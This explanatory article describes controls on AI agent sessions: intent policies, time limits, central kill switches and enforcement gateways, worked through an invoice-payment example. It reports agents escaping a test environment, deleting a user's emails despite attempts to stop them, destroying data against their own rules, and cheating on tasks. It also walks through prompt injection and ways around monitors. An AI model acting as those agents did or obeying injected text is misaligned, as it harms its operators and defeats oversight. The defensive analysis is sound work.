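# Bounding AI agent sessions with intent policies, time limits and central kill switches

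## Agents, sessions and the three controls

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) run in a loop that lets it call tools and act on the results. Besides returning answers for a person to read, as a chatbot does, an agent can open files, send emails, change records and prepare payments, often taking many steps in a row with nobody checking each one. It does this on an organisation's systems, using the organisation's credentials.

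Agents work in sessions, each a bounded run on one task with its own identity, permissions, start and end. Three controls can keep a session within limits: a policy that compares each action with the declared purpose, a time limit that the agent cannot extend, and a central kill switch that ends the session on command. All three have drawn attention since July 2026, when an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, as IT Brew reported in *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, and agents under test at the UK's AI Security Institute acted against real people and organisations, as the institute disclosed.

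### How a session runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps followed by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, first assembles a prompt from the user's task, standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a description of the working environment. The model responds with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a single request to do something outside the model. The harness carries out the tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model, repeating this cycle until the model produces a message instead of another call.

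A model on its own changes nothing in the world. It outputs a request, which another program may or may not carry out. All three controls depend on this separation between requesting an action and carrying it out.

Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, and that each call lengthens the prompt. When the prompt nears the model's length limit, Codex replaces the accumulated text with a shorter version meant to represent it. An instruction that a user typed early in a long session then remains in the prompt only to the extent that the shorter version preserves it.

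In an invented example, a company's finance team sets an agent to match a week's supplier invoices to purchase orders and prepare payments of up to £5,000 each for a person to approve. The agent makes one tool call every six seconds, or ten a minute, and has a 30-minute limit, so it can make at most 300 calls in the session. If each invoice takes three calls (open it, look up the purchase order, draft the payment), the agent can process at most 100 invoices.

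The parts of such a session sit in different places and often belong to different owners:

| Part | What it does | In the invoice session |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces text, including tool calls | Runs on the model provider's servers |
| Harness | Builds the prompt, carries out tool calls, returns the results | Runs on the company's own server |
| Credentials | Keys and tokens that make a service accept a call | Permission to read invoices and purchase orders and to draft payments |
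| Network | Carries calls and results between the parts | Connections to the model provider and the accounting system |
| Outside services | Hold the data and produce the real effects | Invoice store, accounting system, payment queue |

Credentials deserve more attention than they usually get. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a procurement agent similar to this one. The organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every logged action. The attack succeeds because the access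 was too broad and the organisation never reviewed it again, and it doesn't require a fault in the model.

### What each control bounds

An intent policy limits the actions a session may take. It turns a declared intent, which is a recorded statement of the session's purpose, into rules about tool calls. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) lists what such a policy might contain: permitted and forbidden classes of action, a ceiling on risk, a filter on the tools shown to the model, limits on records, dates and exports, the form of review required, and an expiry time. In that design, the policy can narrow the access an agent already has but never widen it. For a summary request, it might leave only tools that read or transform text. For the invoice agent, the policy would allow reading the week's invoices and the matching purchase orders, and drafting payments of up to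 £5,000. It would refuse everything else, including any change to a supplier's bank details.

The time limit bounds how long the session can act. It has to run on a clock that the agent cannot reset, and its expiry has to remove the agent's ability to act, since an agent that is only notified can carry on. Expiring credentials are one way to do this. Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular, speaking to IT Brew, recommended them so that "the agents don't operate in perpetuity". A time limit works even if nobody notices anything wrong, but it doesn't restrict what the agent does before time runs out. If all 300 calls in the invoice session drafted a payment at the ceiling, £1.5 million would be waiting for approval at the end of the half hour.

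A kill switch lets an authorised person or program end a session early from outside it. With a central kill switch, the command goes out from one place, so nobody has to find the machine the agent is running on. Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, had no such switch in February 2026, when an agent called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of her emails. The OECD incident record *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes repeated remote attempts to stop the agent before she had to step in physically. She switched off her Mac, according to *AI agents behaving badly*, an article from ICAEW, the English accountancy institute.

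Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe a different arrangement, which their company has built and runs in a few private pilots. Every tool call needs an authorisation, which includes checking the state of the kill switch. A stop therefore takes effect on the agent's next action, without waiting for a credential to expire. In the invoice session, the next action is never more than six seconds away, but ten more calls go through for each minute that passes before the switch changes state.

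### The reference monitor

A limit is only as effective as the mechanism that enforces it. Security engineers still judge such mechanisms by a standard from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its defences had mostly kept outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user who already had a legitimate account and could run his own programs. An agent, malicious or not, is in much the same position because it is inside the system, holds valid credentials and composes its actions as it goes.

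The panel proposed the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, this mechanism checks the attempt against a list of what that user's programs may do. Anderson set three requirements for it.

- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements themselves.
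- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that the user can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for analysis and testing to cover completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The report had a practical reason for the last requirement, even though it sounds too strict to meet. The usual way to assess a system was to hire a team to break in. A successful break-in showed the owners some flaws, with no assurance that those were all of them, and they still didn't know whether the system was secure if the team failed.

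The hardware of the Honeywell 635, a commercial system of the time, confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a fair start on a reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Several teams had already broken into it.

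For agents, the equivalent is the enforcement point, a component outside the model, often a gateway, that every tool call must pass through and that can refuse the call. A control is non-bypassable when it covers every path and depends on components that the agent can neither change nor avoid. *ConfGuard* (2026) calls a deterministic policy outside the model the dominant defence pattern. Designs emphasise different requirements. *Kairos* (2026) puts its monitor on the host machine, where every event in either direction invokes it. *Agenra* (2026) focuses on verifiability, with machine-checked proofs for the functions in its core, but it still assumes that nobody can modify the monitor or the path by which calls reach the tools.

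Failures of the "always invoked" requirement are the hardest to notice in a deployment. Codex runs its built-in command-line tool inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach. According to Bolin, the sandbox covers only that tool, and tools that a user connects from elsewhere must supply their own protection. The invoice session would have the same gap if the harness held a password that the accounting system accepted directly, because the agent could then bypass the gateway. Either the gateway alone should hold the password, or the network should block every other route to the accounting system.

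A gateway that receives every call can also check too little. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that permission to reach a payments service does not determine which payments the agent may make. That depends on the recipient and the amount, so the enforcement point has to read both. They also report that a component of their own system, meant to verify records, verified nothing for fifty days while still reporting that it was ready.

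A system that fails closed refuses requests when it cannot reach the enforcement point that should approve them. Oswal and Cadeddu defend this choice but acknowledge that an outage in the control system then becomes an outage in every agent under it. Ten minutes of downtime would block a third of the invoice agent's 300 calls and delay payment to some suppliers. Letting requests through instead would mean ten minutes of payments that no policy has checked. The two engineers accept that simpler checks inside the agent's own process are enough where the set of actions is small and fixed, no outside parties are involved and nobody will ever demand proof of what the agent did, but an agent that pays suppliers does not meet these conditions.

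### Why an instruction in the prompt falls short

The easiest way to set any of these limits is to write it into the prompt, for example by telling the agent to touch only this week's invoices, finish within half an hour, or stop when told. These instructions influence what the model does, but as a security mechanism they fail all of Anderson's requirements.

No component checks a tool call against the agent's written instructions, and the harness carries out whatever call the model emits. Yue had told her agent to confirm before acting. ICAEW also recounts the case of Jeremy Crane, whose company lost data to an agent in the programming tool Cursor while he was watching it. When he asked why, its reply quoted its rule against destructive commands and added "I violated every principle I was given".

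The prompt isn't tamper-proof either, because the model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one sequence of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares this with an older weakness in databases, where text typed into a form could run as a command. Engineers fixed that weakness by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model only predicts the next token (a short piece of text) and has no such separation to enforce, so David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully fixed. He recommends deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do. The invoice agent is directly exposed, since people outside the company write every invoice it reads.

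Compliance with the sentence is also hard to verify, because the model itself has to follow it. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, ran 14,294 trials on 29 model endpoints to test whether text planted in an agent's memory would lead it to delete files that another record told it to preserve. The average rate was 1.21% under the counting rule fixed in advance, 12.9% under a broader rule chosen afterwards, and 20.2% if any deletion counted. It also varied with the wording of the prompts, the standing policy and the period in which the tests ran. These rates describe a tendency under particular conditions and give no assurance about the next call. The prompt-level defences Leong tried worked on some models and could be bypassed.

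Rules in the harness are stronger controls. A hook, for instance, is a small program that can refuse a class of tool call before it runs. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) accepts hooks and lists of approved tools as real controls, but describes them as "inside the blast radius" because whatever goes wrong with the harness can disable them too. The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 similarly warns against relying solely on safeguards built into a model or an agent framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

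Leong also tested an enforcement point outside the model. It rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and none of 83 attempts to delete a file outside the permitted area succeeded. The checks are deterministic, so these results confirm that they work as written but do not measure how well they would resist an attacker who adapts. Inside the permitted area, a component with valid permission induced deletions in 31 of 42 trials, and the monitor allowed them. *Agenra* acknowledges the related limit that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from its policy. A false invoice for £4,900 that matches a genuine purchase order would pass every rule in the invoice session, and only the person approving the payment could catch it.

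## How a task is turned into a policy

How much an enforcement point can catch depends on how its policy is written. The policy starts from a declared intent, which can come from the user who sets the task, the organisation that owns the systems, the developer who configured the agent, or the agent itself. Some of these declarations are better evidence than others of what a session is for.

### Who declares the intent

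The user's request is the most specific evidence of what a session is for, because the other parties rarely know. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* distinguishes the request as typed, a program's interpretation of it, the part of that interpretation that existing permissions allow, and the record that the gateway finally enforces. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a Microsoft paper by Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), treats the request as untrusted, since a user may be mistaken, ask for something outside the agent's job or be attacking the agent. The two positions are compatible, because a finance clerk's request is good evidence of what the clerk wants but doesn't show that the clerk is entitled to it.

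Users can also set general rules in advance, but in one study most of these rules only deferred the decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action individually, a second relied on a model's review, and a third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The group with standing rules blocked less overreach than the other two, by 20.1 percentage points compared with the first group and 14.5 compared with the second. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they themselves approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

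Organisations and developers declare intent through policies, job descriptions, system instructions and the choice of tools. Copty and colleagues rank organisational policy first, then the agent's role, then the developer's configuration. A lower source may fill a gap left by a higher one but may not permit anything the higher one forbids. These declarations are harder for outsiders to tamper with than a prompt, but they are written before the task, so they can't determine details such as which invoices matter this week.

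The agent's own declaration is the weakest basis for permission, though it has some value as evidence. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, built a harness that refuses to run a shell command until the model has stated what type of act it is and why. The harness then compares the stated type with the files that actually changed. They tested it on programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Two open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs, and their stated reasons disclosed the cheating in 44 of them. The file comparison caught a false declaration in only three runs, all among those 44, so neither check revealed the cheating in the other five. Detection therefore depended on the models disclosing their cheating, in a test where they faced no penalty for doing so.

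None of these declarations can establish what somebody wanted. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, separate two questions that the word "verified" tends to merge. A later check can give a definite answer on whether an action stayed within its rules, but whether it did what the user had in mind can only be estimated, because nobody can inspect the user's mind afterwards and feedback mostly measures what the user will tolerate. They therefore find the name of the Verifiable Intent standard misleading, though they consider its engineering sound. Mastercard and Google released the standard in early 2026 to tie an agent's purchases cryptographically to a person's authorisation.

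### From a request to a certificate

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* describes the translation in the most detail. The gateway begins with only the user's authenticated message. Attachments, web pages, tool results and the agent's memory may inform the agent's planning but may not contribute to the policy.

A classifier (rules, a model or both) then assigns the request to one or more of ten intent classes: read, summarise, transform, create, update, delete, export, delegate, administer and unknown. Each class limits the effects the agent can have. "Delete", for instance, permits only a narrow set of named targets and requires a review first. An ambiguous request is classed as "unknown", which leaves the agent with minimal tools until someone clarifies the task.

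The gateway records the outcome in a short-lived intent certificate. The certificate holds the limits that the session policy will use, a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the request, and the classifier's confidence in its interpretation. The full design also ties the certificate to one user, application and session, and to the versions of the policy and tool list in force, so that nobody can reuse it elsewhere. In the paper's example, a certificate for summarising a week's records permits reading and summarising, specifies the dates, forbids exporting or changing the records, and lasts five minutes.

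From the certificate the gateway derives a session policy, and with it filters the list of tools that the model will see. The static policy is the organisation's standing set of permissions for the agent. If V is the set of tools that the static policy allows, and P(t) equals 1 when the session policy allows tool t, then the visible set is

V′ = { t ∈ V : P(t) = 1 }

The gateway first builds V, then removes every tool that the session policy rejects. No step adds a tool, so V′ is always a subset of V, whatever the certificate contains. Suppose the static policy lets the invoice agent read invoices, read purchase orders, draft payments and export the ledger, while a faulty certificate lets it read both kinds of document, draft payments and release payments. The gateway removes the export tool because the certificate doesn't include it, and the agent never gets the release tool because it wasn't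 in V. An attacker with complete control of the certificate could at worst prevent the gateway from removing any tools.

That guarantee doesn't cover whether the policy fits the request. In the paper's 198 trials with three open-weight models, each involving an attack or an ambiguous request, the system carried out no unsafe action but accepted 40 drafts that exceeded the request. In 24 of these, the amount was higher than the user had asked for, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to catch it. In a separate test, the models correctly identified the class of a request in 73% to 85% of cases, but the exact records in scope in only 18% to 58%. For the invoice agent, a certificate could correctly permit drafting payments but omit the £5,000 ceiling.

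No unsafe actions occurred, but none of the 108 legitimate trials ran to completion without review either. Thirty-six produced a draft, and 67 failed because the model had written the tool call badly. When the researchers re-scored the recorded trials under stricter checks on the limits, unsafe drafts fell from 40 to zero, but useful drafts also fell from 36 to 15. The researchers did not test real models without certificates for comparison, so the certificates' own contribution is unknown.

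Certificates expire so that permission for one request does not last into later parts of the conversation. A certificate can expire after a set time, after a number of turns or when the permitted action is complete. A set time also serves as a time limit on the session. A task with several stages gets several certificates. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete one, the first certificate covers only finding and showing the duplicates, and the gateway issues the second after the user has picked the record.

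### Policies written in advance

A system that writes a new policy for every request may write different policies for identical requests. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, measured this by having a model repeatedly generate policies for the same functions, with its randomness set to zero. The average similarity was about 0.76, and the policies were much more similar in structure (0.91) than in meaning (0.60).

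CSAgent moves policy writing to the development stage, where developers can use a slower, stronger model and read what it produces. For each function in an application, the model predicts the purposes a user might have and writes a policy for each. The system later looks up the function, then the intent, then the policy. For example, if the user asks to delete a particular file, that file must appear in the request and must not be critical to the system. If the user wants to clear out temporary files, each file deleted must be in a temporary folder and old enough.

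When a request arrives, a model only has to choose matching intents from this prepared list, which it does while the agent is already working on the task. If the list has no suitable intent or function, the system asks the user or tells the agent to plan again.

Across three benchmarks, CSAgent blocked 99.36% of attacks, increased running time by 6.83% and reduced task completion by 9.33%. The first figure is based on a geometric mean of the three attack success rates (1.97%, 1.21% and 0.11%), which gives extra weight to the lowest rate. Their plain average is 1.1%. The slowdown varied widely and was 48% on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which attackers try to hijack simulated agents through planted text. Gong and colleagues also prove that the system never executes an unsafe operation, but the proof assumes complete policies, which they accept are unrealistic to write. On the other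 two benchmarks, gaps in the generated policies let some attacks through. One round of revision closed those gaps, at least for those tests.

CSAgent has an advantage for routine work because everyone who runs the same application gets the same reviewed policy. It is weaker when a user makes a request that no developer predicted.

### A profile of the agent's job

Copty and colleagues' Intent Profile instead describes the agent's whole job, so one profile applies to every session until the configuration or the governing policies change. A model extracts the profile from the organisational, role and developer sources. It has five parts: the agent's purpose, the tasks it may perform, the tools it may use and how, the data it may access, and the behaviour it must refuse or escalate.

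A request gets one of four labels based on this profile. It is *benign* if it fits the agent's job, and *out-of-scope* if it is innocent but outside that job, as when a clerk asks the invoice agent to write a job advertisement. *Abusive* requests are deliberate attempts to turn the agent to another use without attacking security. *Malicious* requests are explicit attacks, such as text in an invoice that tells the agent to ignore its rules.

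To test whether the profile helps, the team built a benchmark of 887 interactions across 35 invented agents. They chose each interaction's label before a model wrote its text, then had a second model reject samples that did not fit their label. They checked 100 of the remaining samples by hand and found 98 correct. Two of the three experiments used this benchmark, and the third used 10,536 recorded runs from AgentDojo.

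| Experiment | Measure | With the Intent Profile | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a request before the agent acts | Macro-F1 | 79% | 45% with the raw policies and configuration; 43% with the interaction alone |
| Find completed runs in which an attack succeeded | AUROC | 0.949 | 0.909 for AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor; 0.897 with the raw configuration |
| Rewrite or block input before the agent reads it | Correct outcomes | 85% | 78% for DataFilter, an existing filter; 69% with no protection |

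F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly, with recall, the share of true cases that were flagged. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label. AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen successful attack higher than a randomly chosen run of any other kind.

In the first experiment, giving the classifier all the raw documents raised its score by only two points, so nearly all the gain came from organising them. About half of that gain came from out-of-scope requests, where F1 rose from 8% to 76%. These requests look harmless, and a classifier cannot recognise them without a clear description of the job.

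The AgentDojo result has the advantage that the state of the simulated environment determined whether an attack had succeeded, rather than a model's opinion. However, AUROC does not reflect the alarm threshold an operator chooses. At the fixed threshold that Copty and colleagues also report, 95.9% of AlignmentCheck's alarms were correct, against 75.9% with the profile. In the third experiment, which relied on simulated responses, the profile-based filter lowered success on legitimate requests from 97% to 91%. Adding the profile to the agent's system instructions gave a smaller benefit, 83% against 81% for the best rival method.

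Given these error rates, the Intent Profile is better suited to a component that flags concerns than to one that makes the final decision. It can detect when a permitted tool is being used for the wrong purpose, which the filtering rule cannot do, although the filtering rule gives the same answer every time.

### The invoice agent's policy

Suppose the clerk types, "Match this week's supplier invoices to purchase orders and prepare payments of up to £5,000 each for me to approve." A policy for the session might look like this.

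| Rule | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted classes | Read; create drafts | The request |
| Forbidden classes | Update, delete, export, delegate, administer | Organisation |
| Records | Invoices received from 30 November to 4 December, and the purchase orders they cite | The request |
| Payee | The supplier and bank account held in the company's supplier register | Organisation |
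| Amount | No more than the purchase order, and never above £5,000 | Organisation; the request |
| Number | One draft per invoice | Organisation |
| Outcome | A draft in the approval queue; no release of funds | The request |
| Unmatched invoices | List them for a person | Developer |
| Expiry | 30 minutes after the start, or when the last invoice is done | Organisation |

About half of these rules are absent from the request, and no clerk would think to type them. If 80 invoices arrived that week, the time limit and the £5,000 ceiling alone would allow drafts totalling £1.5 million. The rules missing from the request lower that maximum to £400,000.

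*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper led by NVIDIA researchers, uses a money-transfer tool to illustrate the problem that the payee and amount rules address. If a rule accepts a recipient only from the user's words, it blocks a legitimate request to pay a bill, because the recipient's details are in the bill. A rule that restricts the recipient but not the amount lets an attacker inflate a repayment to a friend by doctoring a web page. The invoice policy takes the payee and amount from records that suppliers cannot write to.

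### Where the translation goes wrong

**A vague task gives a broad policy.** *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which sets no spending ceiling, no acceptable airports and no rule on non-refundable tickets. "Sort out this week's invoices" could likewise mean paying them, disputing them or correcting a supplier's details. The usual solution is to ask the user. The certificate design seeks clarification when confidence is low, and *ClawGuard* (2026) instructs the model that writes its rules to omit anything the task doesn't require and to refer doubtful actions to the user. Xiang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model would sometimes have to ask, because only the user knows, for example, which emails count as urgent.

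Questions take up users' attention, though, and users don't always answer them well. In Yan's study, the group with standing rules approved most of the overreach it was asked about, although the group that decided on every action did better. Bhatia and Neuman warn that a system that asks too often trains its users to approve without looking. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs that fill the gaps from a user's known or predicted preferences. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests showing the user a readable scope to approve or narrow, or keeping approved templates for common tasks, and notes that neither has formal guarantees yet. A template suits the invoice agent because the task recurs every week and somebody can review the policy once, without time pressure.

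**A policy derived from a wrong task will also be wrong.** If the clerk types £50,000 by mistake, a certificate will record £50,000. Only a limit from another source can catch the error, which is the practical reason for ranking organisational policy above the request. A system may also misread a correct request. CSAgent reduces this risk by making the model choose from a short list and comparing the choice with the wording of the request. Gong and colleagues expect a wrong choice to lead to a refusal more often than to an unsafe action. This is plausible, but they did not measure it separately.

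Bhatia and Neuman recommend reporting two results for each action, a definite one on whether it follows the rules and an openly uncertain one on whether it matches the intent. They also recommend requiring more confidence when an action is hard to reverse. A reasonable guess would then be enough to draft a payment but not to release the money.

**Outside text can shape the policy.** If the program that writes the policy reads the invoices first, suppliers can influence what the agent may do. The defence is to control what that program reads. ClawGuard gives it only the system instructions and the user's task. *MasDrift* (2026) has the policy written by a separate authorisation agent that sees the request and the list of tools. Separation matters because, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out, letting a model write the policy that governs it is circular, and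 a manipulated prompt could exploit this to gain authority.

The tool list remains a weak point. Outside developers write many tool descriptions, and Yan notes that no central authority checks whether these descriptions match what the tools do. In the certificate trials, 16 of the 40 unsafe drafts came from tests in which misleading tool information steered the agent towards a draft that looked like an ordinary new record. The organisation can limit the damage by approving the tool list and refusing changes to it during a session.

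**Legitimate work changes course.** This is the hardest of the four problems, because the obvious solution, a policy that adapts during the task, reopens the previous one by letting outside data influence the rules. When an agent is asked to find out why a service keeps crashing, nobody can tell at the start which log files it will need. Xiang and colleagues give another case, in which a user asks an agent to invite a new colleague to a messaging service and says that the details are in somebody's inbox. The narrowest correct policy would name the colleague and the channels, but the agent can get both only by reading the message. A policy fixed at the start will therefore be too tight or too loose.

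This problem arises for the invoice agent when a supplier issues a credit note that reduces the amount due. The policy above doesn't cover credit notes, so the agent must either leave the invoice for a person or request wider access based on text an outsider wrote. Xiang and colleagues propose that a model judge such requests without seeing the outside text. It would see only a structured record of the steps so far and the proposed change, such as "add read access to credit notes from supplier 212". This gives an attacker far less opportunity to influence the judge, but a harmful change may still look reasonable in the record, and Xiang and colleagues accept that a learned judge can't give a complete guarantee. *MasDrift* is stricter. In one of its two variants, the policy travels with the task from agent to agent, and each agent can narrow it but not widen it.

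Existing tests are a poor measure of how much either approach reduces the work agents complete in practice. According to Xiang and colleagues, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy partway through. The losses in completed work reported for CSAgent and similar systems on AgentDojo are therefore a poor guide to jobs such as debugging, where almost every step depends on the one before.

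## How each action is checked against the policy

The enforcement point has to check each of the agent's tool calls against the policy. The comparison takes little time, but deciding what to compare is harder because a call can use a permitted tool for a permitted purpose and still send money to the wrong account.

### The path of one call

Suppose the invoice agent has read invoice 1047 and found the matching purchase order. The model outputs a request to use the payment tool in draft mode, with the invoice number, the supplier's number (212) and the amount (£4,200) as arguments. The harness sends this request to the gateway along with facts the model should not be able to choose, such as the calling agent, the user and the session.

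The gateway then looks for rules that cover the call. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for running agents, a call goes through only if a "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which only a user called John may process refunds, and only up to a limit. The page describes the limit as $500 or less, but the rule itself only allows amounts below $500. The gateway enforces the rule as written, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

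Some designs check each call separately against the task and the organisation's policy. Oracle A-Team, a technical group at the software company Oracle, built a prototype that does this. In its example, a user asks an agent for the month's sales report. The agent may read the report but not delete it, even though the user could, because deletion isn't part of the task. If the agent tries to read another team's private report, the task check might allow the call because the user asked for a report, but the policy check would block it.

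*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes IntentFlow, a system that checks each argument of a call. It first converts the values to a standard form, because two addresses can look identical but contain different characters. It then decides whether to allow each value, rewrite it, refer it to a person or block it, and applies the strictest of these decisions to the whole call. After allowing a call, IntentFlow stores a hash of the tool name and arguments and recomputes it just before the tool runs. If either has changed, the call fails.

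When a call passes, the gateway forwards it to the tool and returns the result. Otherwise the accounting system never receives the call, and the agent gets a refusal.

### KAIJU's gate

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, describe a gate with a rule short enough to give in full. A call runs only if all three of these conditions hold:

t ∈ S

I(t, p) ≤ min(σ, c)

C(t, p, u) = allow

Here t is the tool, p its parameters and u the user. S is the scope, the list of tools the agent may use. I is the impact of the call, which is 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. The intent ceiling σ is the highest impact the session may have, and c is a cap on that tool. C is the result from a clearance service, an outside program that decides whether the call may access a given resource.

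Of these values, the model chooses only the tool and its parameters. The organisation's policy sets the scope and the caps, and the tool's author declares the impact, which can depend on the parameters. What started the session determines the intent ceiling, which is 0 for a routine scheduled job, 1 for a human operator and 2 for an explicit override.

Suppose the invoice agent's payment tool has an impact of 1 when it drafts a payment and 2 when it releases one. The clerk started the session, so σ is 1, and the company has capped the tool at 1.

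| Test | Draft £4,200 to supplier 212 | Release the same payment |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tool in scope? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the impact within the ceiling? | Yes: 1 ≤ min(1, 1) | No: 2 > min(1, 1) |
| Does the clearance service agree? | Yes: the account matches the supplier register | The gate never contacts it |
| Result | The draft goes to the approval queue | The call fails |

The cap would matter if a manager had started the session with an override. The intent ceiling would then be 2, but min(2, 1) is 1, so the gate would still not release the money. The gate runs the clearance test last because only that test needs a network request, and it blocks the action if the service doesn't respond.

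"Intent" here means a level of authority, not what the user wants. In one of Guerin and Guerin's examples, a user at level 1 asks the agent to delete a temporary file, and the gate blocks the request because deletion has an impact of 2. A session that matches invoices and one that emails customers could also both run at level 1, and only the scope and the clearance service would distinguish them.

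Guerin and Guerin argue that dividing the decision among several authorities protects the gate if one of them makes a mistake. This is true only where the tests overlap. If someone sets the intent ceiling too high, the caps still apply. But in the invoice example, only the clearance service checks who receives the money, so if it approves a fraudster's account, no other test will catch the error.

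### AgentCap's tokens and false declarations

AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) divides the check into two steps. A policy engine decides whether to issue a token for a call, and a gateway in front of the tool verifies the token before forwarding the call. The token is a signed record of the agent, action, resource, declared intent and session. It also has an expiry time and a budget, which is the number of calls it covers. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. An attacker who takes over the agent therefore has little standing authority and must get past the policy engine again for each payment.

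The engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold. The agent must not be in isolation after earlier trouble, and its trust score must be high enough. The requested capability must exist in the policy's catalogue, the declared intent must be on that capability's list, and protected arguments must come from acceptable sources. The agent must hold valid tokens from the same session for any prerequisite steps, such as checking the balance. The new token must not complete a forbidden combination.

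The intent condition offers limited protection because it checks only the purpose that the agent declares. The sample policy allows two purposes for sending money: paying a bill and sending a payment. If a hijacked agent declares that it is paying a bill while it pays an attacker, the declaration passes. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge this, writing of the intent that "the model supplies it". In their AgentDojo tests, each tool's description showed the model the permitted intents, so a misled model only had to pick one.

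A pass therefore shows that the capability has an approved use and that the agent named that use, but not that the call serves it. The declaration still prevents the agent from using a token issued for one stated purpose while declaring another. It also gives investigators a statement to compare with what happened, although Bobadilla and colleagues found that such a comparison exposed few false declarations.

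The check on sources does more to stop an agent that declares a false purpose. The policy author marks some arguments as protected and some sources as untrusted, and AgentCap rejects a protected argument if its value appears only in untrusted material. For example, if the payee's account number appears only in an invoice, the engine refuses the token whatever purpose the agent declares. The call can proceed if the number also appears in the supplier register, which the company trusts.

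This protection covers only the arguments that the policy's writer chose to protect. The sample policy protects a payment's recipient but not its amount, and the policy language has no field for a maximum amount, so the company would have to enforce the £5,000 ceiling elsewhere. In the tests, some of the successful attacks used arguments that the policy didn't protect or fields that it didn't mark as untrusted. None of the five smaller experiments on AgentCap's mechanisms isolates the effect of the intent list, so its contribution is unknown.

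### Rules that take account of earlier calls

A rule that checks each call separately can miss harm that builds up over several calls. An agent barred from drafting a £20,000 payment could draft five of £4,000, each below the limit. The danger of a single payment may also depend on earlier events. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a transfer is dangerous because of where its payee came from, and a deletion because nobody approved it. The paper cites STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from calls that each look harmless, whose creators report success rates above 90%.

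AgentCore's ordinary rules use Cedar, a language that by design gives the same answer to the same request regardless of what came before (InfoQ, 2026). This makes the rules easy to audit, but they can't describe a sequence of requests.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines each policy as a set of permitted sequences of actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. The policy can't specify the recipient or the amount at the start, because the agent has to look them up. A list of allowed tools would have to permit payments of any size to anyone. Sapien can require the agent to read the transactions first and then limit the payment to a sender and an amount that appear in them.

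A model writes the policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions before the agent starts work. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy allows a payment only after the agent has read the list of invoices, only to Acme, and only for an amount found in that list.

Sapien tracks how far the agent has got through the permitted sequence and what each earlier call returned. Sometimes the history has more than one interpretation. If an agent has to forward one email and answer another, an inbox search could belong to either job. Sapien keeps both possibilities open until a later call rules one out, and refuses a call only if no remaining possibility permits it.

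Sapien can also extend a policy when the work changes course. If the user says "do the tasks on my to-do list", the first policy allows the agent only to fetch the list. A model then writes the rest of the policy from the list's contents, so anyone who can edit the list can influence the policy. Tiffany and colleagues consider this acceptable because the user has chosen to delegate to the list, but it would be risky to apply the same reasoning to a document that a supplier can edit.

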